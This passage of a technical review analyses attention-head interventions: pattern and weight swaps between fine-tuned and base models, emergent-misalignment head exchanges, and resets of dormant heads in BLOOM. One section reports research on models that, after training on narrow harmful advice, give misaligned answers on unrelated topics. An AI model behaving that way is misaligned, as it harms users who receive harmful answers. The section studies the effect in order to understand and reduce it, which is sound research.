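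$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

The share was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu 3 8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo 2 7B. All correct answers to questions without a hint stayed correct.

In the first controls for Tulu, some random sets of six layers moved as much of the difference as the chosen layers did. These sets included layer 17, which contains the most important writer head, and swapping this layer alone moved 0.68 and 0.64 of the difference. For each model family, Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets that excluded the six chosen layers and all reader and writer layers. None moved as much as 0.3 of the difference in either direction. These results support the claim that the difference depends on the excluded layers, but Gupta and colleagues found the role of layer 17 on the same questions, so its importance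 needs to be tested on new ones.

The sample was also small (57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo), and the percentages describe a small gap. On a similar set of questions, the last training stage had raised the probability of the hinted answer by only about 6 percentage points more than before.

Swapping attention patterns differs from copying weights because the donor's patterns reflect everything its earlier layers have computed. Gupta and colleagues also exchanged queries, keys and values separately, and exchanging the queries had the largest effect, between 0.46 and 0.57. But queries are the product $XW_Q$, so they can differ because $W_Q$ changed or because $X$ did. Copying the query weights of these six layers from one checkpoint into the other would help separate these two causes.

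### Why a head can matter without carrying the difference

A head can be essential to a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced even if its own weights didn't change, as in the second row of the invented example. The head may already have been able to respond to a certain signal, and fine-tuning may have changed earlier layers so that they produce it.

Gupta and colleagues raised the share of hints that the Llama base model followed from 0.22 to 0.69 without changing any weights, by placing eight turns of ordinary conversation before each question. Resetting the outputs of the three reader heads and three writer heads then undid 53% of the newly switched answers, compared with about 2% for random heads. Nearly all of the effect came from the writer heads.

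In another test, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' residual streams on questions without hints, and added it to the base model at a single layer below all six heads. The base model then followed 87% of the hints, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random direction of similar size left it at 18%. With the average difference added, the base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model, so the change may also have made the model worse in general.

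*Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model can lose its fine-tuned behaviour when it receives its base model's activations at one layer, even though all the later layers keep their fine-tuned weights.

Copying a head's weights from one model into another measures how much the head contributes to the difference between them, not how important it is to either one. If the head's weights are the same in both models, copying them changes nothing, even if deleting the head would make both models perform much worse.

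### Exchanging head outputs between misaligned models

The same distinction matters for a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they inserted each head's output into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

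Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model made misaligned answers less common.

| Training data | Share of misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads' outputs | After replacing random heads' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir then exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. They measured how much of the heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers each exchange recovered. Using the original model's outputs would score 0, and using the version's own would score 1. The average scores for the six exchanges ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the heads were at least partly interchangeable.

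Both experiments used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers in the second all came from the medical version. More importantly here, each transferred output also depends on the donor's earlier layers. Haseeb and Tahir's training could change every attention and feed-forward block, so the common cause may be a signal that all three versions learned to produce in those earlier layers. Copying the three heads' weights would test whether the heads themselves learned the same thing.

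### Cases where copied weights do carry the change

Copying attention weights between models sometimes works. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) copied one head from a late checkpoint into an early checkpoint of the same training run. The copy included all four of the head's weight slices and its own biases, but left the layer's shared output bias unchanged. The head then computed its output from the early model's residual stream. This changed the early model's behaviour, which the paper calls partial sufficiency. What the head had learned was useful even among less-trained components, but it didn't reproduce all of the late model's behaviour.

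Nief and colleagues found that attention output weights matter when a model learns new facts. They fine-tuned language models on 1,000 invented facts about which actors appear together in a film. Then they ran a mixture of the original and fine-tuned models that could switch weights from one token to the next, which an ordinary weight edit can't do. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none of it.

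Nief and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models to separate the new facts from the general style of the task. Both had seen the same kind of sentence, but only one had learned the facts in the direction that the test required. In Gemma and Llama models, copying the attention output weights (W_O) and the feed-forward blocks from that model into the other at the last token worked nearly as well as copying the complete attention layers and feed-forward blocks. Copying the feed-forward blocks alone did clearly worse. So W_O carried part of the new knowledge, while the query, key and value weights added little once both models knew the task. The experiment copied W_O for all heads together, so it doesn't show which heads carried that knowledge.

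This suggests that the effect of copying a head's weights depends on what the training changed. New facts may require new output weights in the attention layers, while a new response to instructions or hints can come from new inputs to heads that change little. Only a few studies have tried this kind of copying, and they differ in too many other respects to establish this as a rule.

### Split products and shared coordinates

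Copying W_Q without W_K creates a head that neither model contains. A head's attention depends on the product $W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$. If fine-tuning changes the two slices by $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$, the product becomes

$$(W_Q^h + \Delta_Q)(W_K^h + \Delta_K)^\top = W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top + \Delta_Q (W_K^h)^\top + W_Q^h \Delta_K^\top + \Delta_Q \Delta_K^\top$$

Weight Patching transfers only the second of these four terms and leaves out the last two. For values and outputs, it likewise transfers $W_V^h \Delta_O$ but not the terms that contain $\Delta_V$. If fine-tuning had redirected a head's attention entirely by changing its key weights, copying its query and output slices would miss the change. This is a gap in Sun and colleagues' evidence about heads. It matters less for Gupta and colleagues' null result, because they also copied whole attention layers, which keeps each product intact.

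Copying only one factor of each product can also make equivalent heads appear to differ. In the two-head example, suppose head 1 in a second model has its query and value columns doubled and its key column and output row halved. The head still computes the same function and writes (1.5, 1.5) at token 2, so copying all four slices into the first model would change nothing. But copying only the query column and the output row changes the attention split from 3:1 to 9:1, which raises the weighted average from 1.5 to 1.8. The halved output row then turns this into (0.9, 0.9).

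This is unlikely to cause much trouble in a fine-tuned pair, because both models start from the same weights and often stay close. In Tulu 3 8B, the final stage of reinforcement learning changed the weights by only about 0.07%. The first-order estimate also stays the same if both models are rescaled in the same way, because each weight change grows by the same factor that its gradient shrinks by.

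Models that weren't trained from a shared checkpoint may represent the same information in different directions of their residual streams, and the order and coordinates of their heads are also arbitrary. If so, a head copied from one to the other would read directions that mean something else in the new model and write vectors that later layers can't use. A researcher would first have to match the heads and translate between the two residual streams. If the copy then failed, the translation could be the cause.

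## Resetting a head's weights and training it again

Resetting a head means giving it random weights and training it again. This tests what the head could learn to do at its location in the network, whereas deleting a head or copying another model's weights into it tests weights that training has already produced. The most detailed reset experiment was on heads that look inactive because they put nearly all their attention on the first token.

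### Heads that look inactive

A head with nothing relevant to copy still has to attend to something, often an attention sink such as the first token. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that the value vectors at such tokens are much smaller than those at other tokens, so the head writes almost nothing. They call a head dormant when this happens. Dormancy can depend on the text. For example, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (counting from zero) is dormant on Wikipedia articles but active on computer code from GitHub.

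Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, 2025) measured how common inactive heads are in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They used 12 scores, based on where a head attends, how large its value vectors are, or how large its output is. For each input, they zeroed the output of every head whose score passed a chosen threshold, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

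On average, the new scores allowed more than 12% of the heads to be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token allowed over 7 percentage points fewer. This comparison favours the new scores, because it uses the best of eleven for each model but only one score based on first-token attention. In a fairer test on three models, one fixed score based on output size allowed 8.6% of heads to be zeroed, compared with 2.6% for first-token attention.

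Scoring heads by their attention to the first token misses some of them because models differ in which tokens act as sinks. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo 2 7B also uses later ones. Different scores also select different heads: when each was used to select about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, even the two most similar scores had less than three quarters of their selections in common.

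Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for each input, and a head that is idle on one question may be needed for the next, so the 12% is not the share of heads that one could delete permanently. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted sink heads permanently in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

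### The BLOOM repair experiment

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) disputes that sink heads are spare. The experiment used BLOOM-1b7, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers of 16 heads. Schallon ran a diagnostic prompt through the model and averaged each head's attention to the first token over all positions. Heads with an average above 0.5 counted as collapsed, and the rest counted as healthy unless their attention was extremely concentrated elsewhere.

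The repair has four steps:

1. Fill the query, key and value slices of each collapsed head with random numbers.
2. Set the head's slice of W_O to zero.
3. Freeze all other weights.
4. Train the reset heads on a small collection of text.

After the second step, the head outputs nothing, regardless of its random weights. At the start of retraining, no random vectors from the head therefore reach later layers, but the model has still lost everything the old head contributed, exactly as if the head had been deleted.

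The head can nevertheless learn. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_O^h} = (Z^h)^\top G, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Z^h} = G\,(W_O^h)^\top = 0$$

When the output slice starts at zero, the first update changes only that slice. Its gradient is generally nonzero because the random value weights make $Z^h$ nonzero. The query, key and value weights begin to change once the output slice is nonzero. If the value slice (and any value bias) also started at zero, all of these gradients would be zero and the head's output would stay at zero.

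Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had used the same method on inactive neurons in networks that play video games, giving each neuron random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. They also tried random outgoing weights, which worked equally well or worse. Unlike Schallon, they compared the resets with ordinary training, and the networks with resets played better.

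### What the repair changed

Schallon first reset 108 heads in layers 5 to 22 and trained them, then did the same with the 39 collapsed heads that remained. The training text was a curated collection that included philosophy, code and web markup.

| | Original | After the first pass | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heads, of 384 | 242 | 341 | 379 |
| Collapsed heads | 139 | 39 | 1 |
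| Other heads | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Training perplexity | 16.99 | 15.13 | 15.10 |
| Perplexity on 12 held-out prompts | 21.45 | 27.52 | 28.76 |

The repaired model predicted its training text better but the held-out prompts considerably worse. Schallon attributes the worse predictions to specialisation in the training text. To check this, Schallon repeated the first pass with about 541,000 tokens from C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. All 108 heads again became healthy within three epochs.

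| | Perplexity on held-out C4 text | Perplexity on the 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.42 | 21.45 |
| Reset and trained on C4 | 29.30 | 29.59 |
| Reset and trained on the curated text, both passes | 74.11 | 28.76 |

Training on C4 improved predictions of C4 by 9.6%, which fits Schallon's explanation. But each repaired model improved only on the kind of text it was trained on and got worse on everything else tested, as one would also expect if the training had damaged the model's general ability. The samples are also small, at 12 short prompts and about 4,000 tokens of C4.

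In a further run, Schallon reset the original 108 heads plus the 18 heads with index 5 in the same layers, 14 of which were healthy. Perplexity was 19.25 just after the reset. It fell to 12.70 after 42 training steps, 25% below the original model's 16.99. After about one epoch, it rose above the original again. Schallon concludes that even healthy heads in the original model are in a poor local optimum.

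The comparison with the first run, which reached 15.13, is uneven because that figure comes from the end of the third epoch, whereas 12.70 is the best value from a step-by-step search within the first epoch. The larger run was at 13.90 by the end of its first epoch. Schallon used one random seed and tried only one index.

Schallon also doesn't make clear which text was used to measure "training perplexity". Schallon explains the later rise by the model memorising its small training collection, but memorising a text lowers perplexity on that text. An appendix states that all perplexity measurements used the 12 prompts, which can't be right either, since the original model has two reported perplexities, 16.99 and 21.45.

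### What counts as recovery

Schallon's main result, the rise from 242 to 379 healthy heads, describes where heads attend but doesn't establish that the model uses them. A head with random weights may count as healthy before it has learned anything.

Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over the current and earlier tokens. At position $t$, the first token then receives a share of $1/t$, so its average share over a text of $n$ tokens is

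$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{t}$$

This is 0.052 for 100 tokens and 0.024 for 250. In the larger run, the averages Schallon lists for retrained heads with index 5 are between 0.021 and 0.079. Those values are compatible with either precise, useful attention or almost no selectivity. Knowing how many heads were healthy after the reset but before any training would help to distinguish the two.

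The pattern also depends on the rest of the model. If the first pass had fixed 108 of the 139 collapsed heads and changed no others, 31 would have remained, but Schallon counted 39. About eight heads that were not reset must therefore have collapsed in the meantime. Schallon identifies two of them in layer 23, above all the layers with reset heads. Their weights were frozen, but their input vectors had changed. Schallon reset both heads in the second pass and counted them as recovered.

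Deleting the retrained heads again would directly test whether they are useful. Schallon doesn't report this test, but its result for the larger run follows from the procedure. If all other weights stayed frozen, zeroing the 126 retrained heads' output slices would restore the model as it was just after the reset, with a perplexity of 19.25. As a group, the retrained heads reduce the loss by $\ln(19.25/12.70) = 0.42$ nats per token. The original weights of the same heads reduced it by $\ln(19.25/16.99) = 0.12$ nats. So the model used the retrained heads more than it had used the original ones on this text.

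This depends on the other weights being frozen, and one of Schallon's numbers casts some doubt on whether they were. A BLOOM-1b7 head is 128 wide and works with vectors of length 2,048, so its four slices contain about 1.05 million weights. The 39 heads in the second pass therefore contain about 41 million weights, close to the 40 million that Schallon reports. The 108 heads in the first pass contain about 113 million, but Schallon reports 302 million, which is the number of weights in all 16 heads of the 18 layers involved. Either this count includes frozen weights, or the first pass trained every head in those layers.

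### Present use and capacity

Deletion measures what a head's present weights do. Let $\mathcal{L}(w)$ be the loss when the head has the weights $w$ and the rest of the model is fixed, let $w_0$ be its present weights, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{del}}$ be the loss without the head. Then

$$\text{present use} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{del}} - \mathcal{L}(w_0), \qquad \text{capacity} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{del}} - \min_w \mathcal{L}(w)$$

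A head's capacity is never smaller than its present use, because the minimum is taken over a set of weights that includes $w_0$. But a head can have no present use and a large capacity. Schallon and the pruning studies can therefore both be right about the same head, since deleting it does little harm and training it could still improve the model.

Resetting and training gives a lower bound on capacity, because training may miss the best weights. For the 126 heads together, the bound is 0.42 nats, but only for the text used in the measurement. Almost any large group of weights could learn something from a new collection of text, so a high capacity on that text doesn't mean that the original training wasted these heads.

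Training the same heads from their present weights would also give a lower bound. The comparison that would isolate the benefit of resetting is

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{trained without a reset}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{trained after a reset})$$

with the same heads, text and number of steps. Schallon doesn't report it. The C4 run changes the text but resets the heads in the same way, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have come from training alone.

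The closest run to this control trained the collapsed heads for 15 epochs without resetting them, and none became healthy. This is good evidence that, with Schallon's training settings, changing the attention patterns required a reset. But Schallon gives no perplexity for this run, and perplexity could have fallen even though the patterns stayed the same. A head that always attends mostly to the first token writes nearly the same vector everywhere, and training can adjust both that vector and what the head copies with its remaining attention to suit the new text.

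The run also doesn't establish Schallon's claim that gradient descent can't escape from this state. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues examined more than 100 checkpoints from the original training of OLMo 2 7B. Head 13 in layer 15 became dormant early and was active again by about 2 trillion tokens, without a reset. Schallon's training collections were millions of times smaller.

### Do head numbers link the layers?

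In BLOOM-1b7, the collapsed heads are concentrated at indices 9 to 15. Schallon attributes this to ALiBi, BLOOM's method of representing word order. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) defines ALiBi as lowering each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Each head has its own fixed slope, which sets how fast the score falls with distance, and heads with higher indices have smaller slopes.

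Schallon wrongly states that the upper indices have the steepest slopes and that the first token receives no penalty. In the paper's table, index 15 has the smallest slope, 0.0039, and index 0 the largest, 0.7071. The first token is the furthest from every later one, so it receives the largest penalty. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.7 at index 0 and 0.39 at index 15. A more likely explanation is that heads with steep slopes can hardly attend to a distant first token, so sinks develop mainly in heads with shallow slopes.

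Schallon also claims that heads with the same index in different layers are linked because they use the same slice of the query, key and value projections. But each layer has its own projection matrices, so columns 1 to 128 of W_Q in one layer have no special connection to the same columns in the next. Without ALiBi, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

With ALiBi, heads that share an index also share a slope, so they might respond similarly to a disturbance. This could explain why, in the C4 run, attention changed more in frozen heads at index 15 than in those at other indices. The average change at index 15 grew from 0.083 at the third epoch to 0.154 at the fifteenth. However, that average covers only four heads, and each of the other indices listed had between two and four.

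### Resets that measure a skill

Other studies judge a reset by whether the model learns a task, which avoids having to define a healthy pattern. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026, not the Dong of the random-attention study) trained small language models on text with no examples of a certain skill, then added some. The longer the models had trained without those examples, the more slowly they learned the skill, and past a certain point they never learned it. Resetting only the query and key weights restored the ability to learn in all six runs, while resetting the value weights restored it in none. Schallon reset all of these at once, so we can't tell from the BLOOM experiment which of them mattered.

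*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tracked collapsed heads in models with 12 to 106 million parameters as the models trained on a series of languages. The share of collapsed heads did not fully explain when the models lost their ability to learn or how severe the loss was, so a count of these heads would not have predicted it reliably.

Even when a model recovers completely after a reset, how fast it recovers can indicate what the old weights did. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) reset parts of a transformer that had learned a graph-search procedure, then retrained the whole model. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in every case. Recovery was fastest after a reset of the feed-forward blocks, followed by the value and output weights, the query and key weights, and finally all attention weights together. As a control, the study reset an equal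 number of randomly chosen feed-forward weights, which did little damage, so the differences in speed reflect which weights were lost and not just how many.

What a head learns after a reset also depends on how training continues. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tried to suppress induction heads by resetting every head that began to behave like one. The model ended up with more induction heads than it would have had without the resets. When the study also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads' past gradients, training stalled, and every head in the model moved towards the induction pattern.
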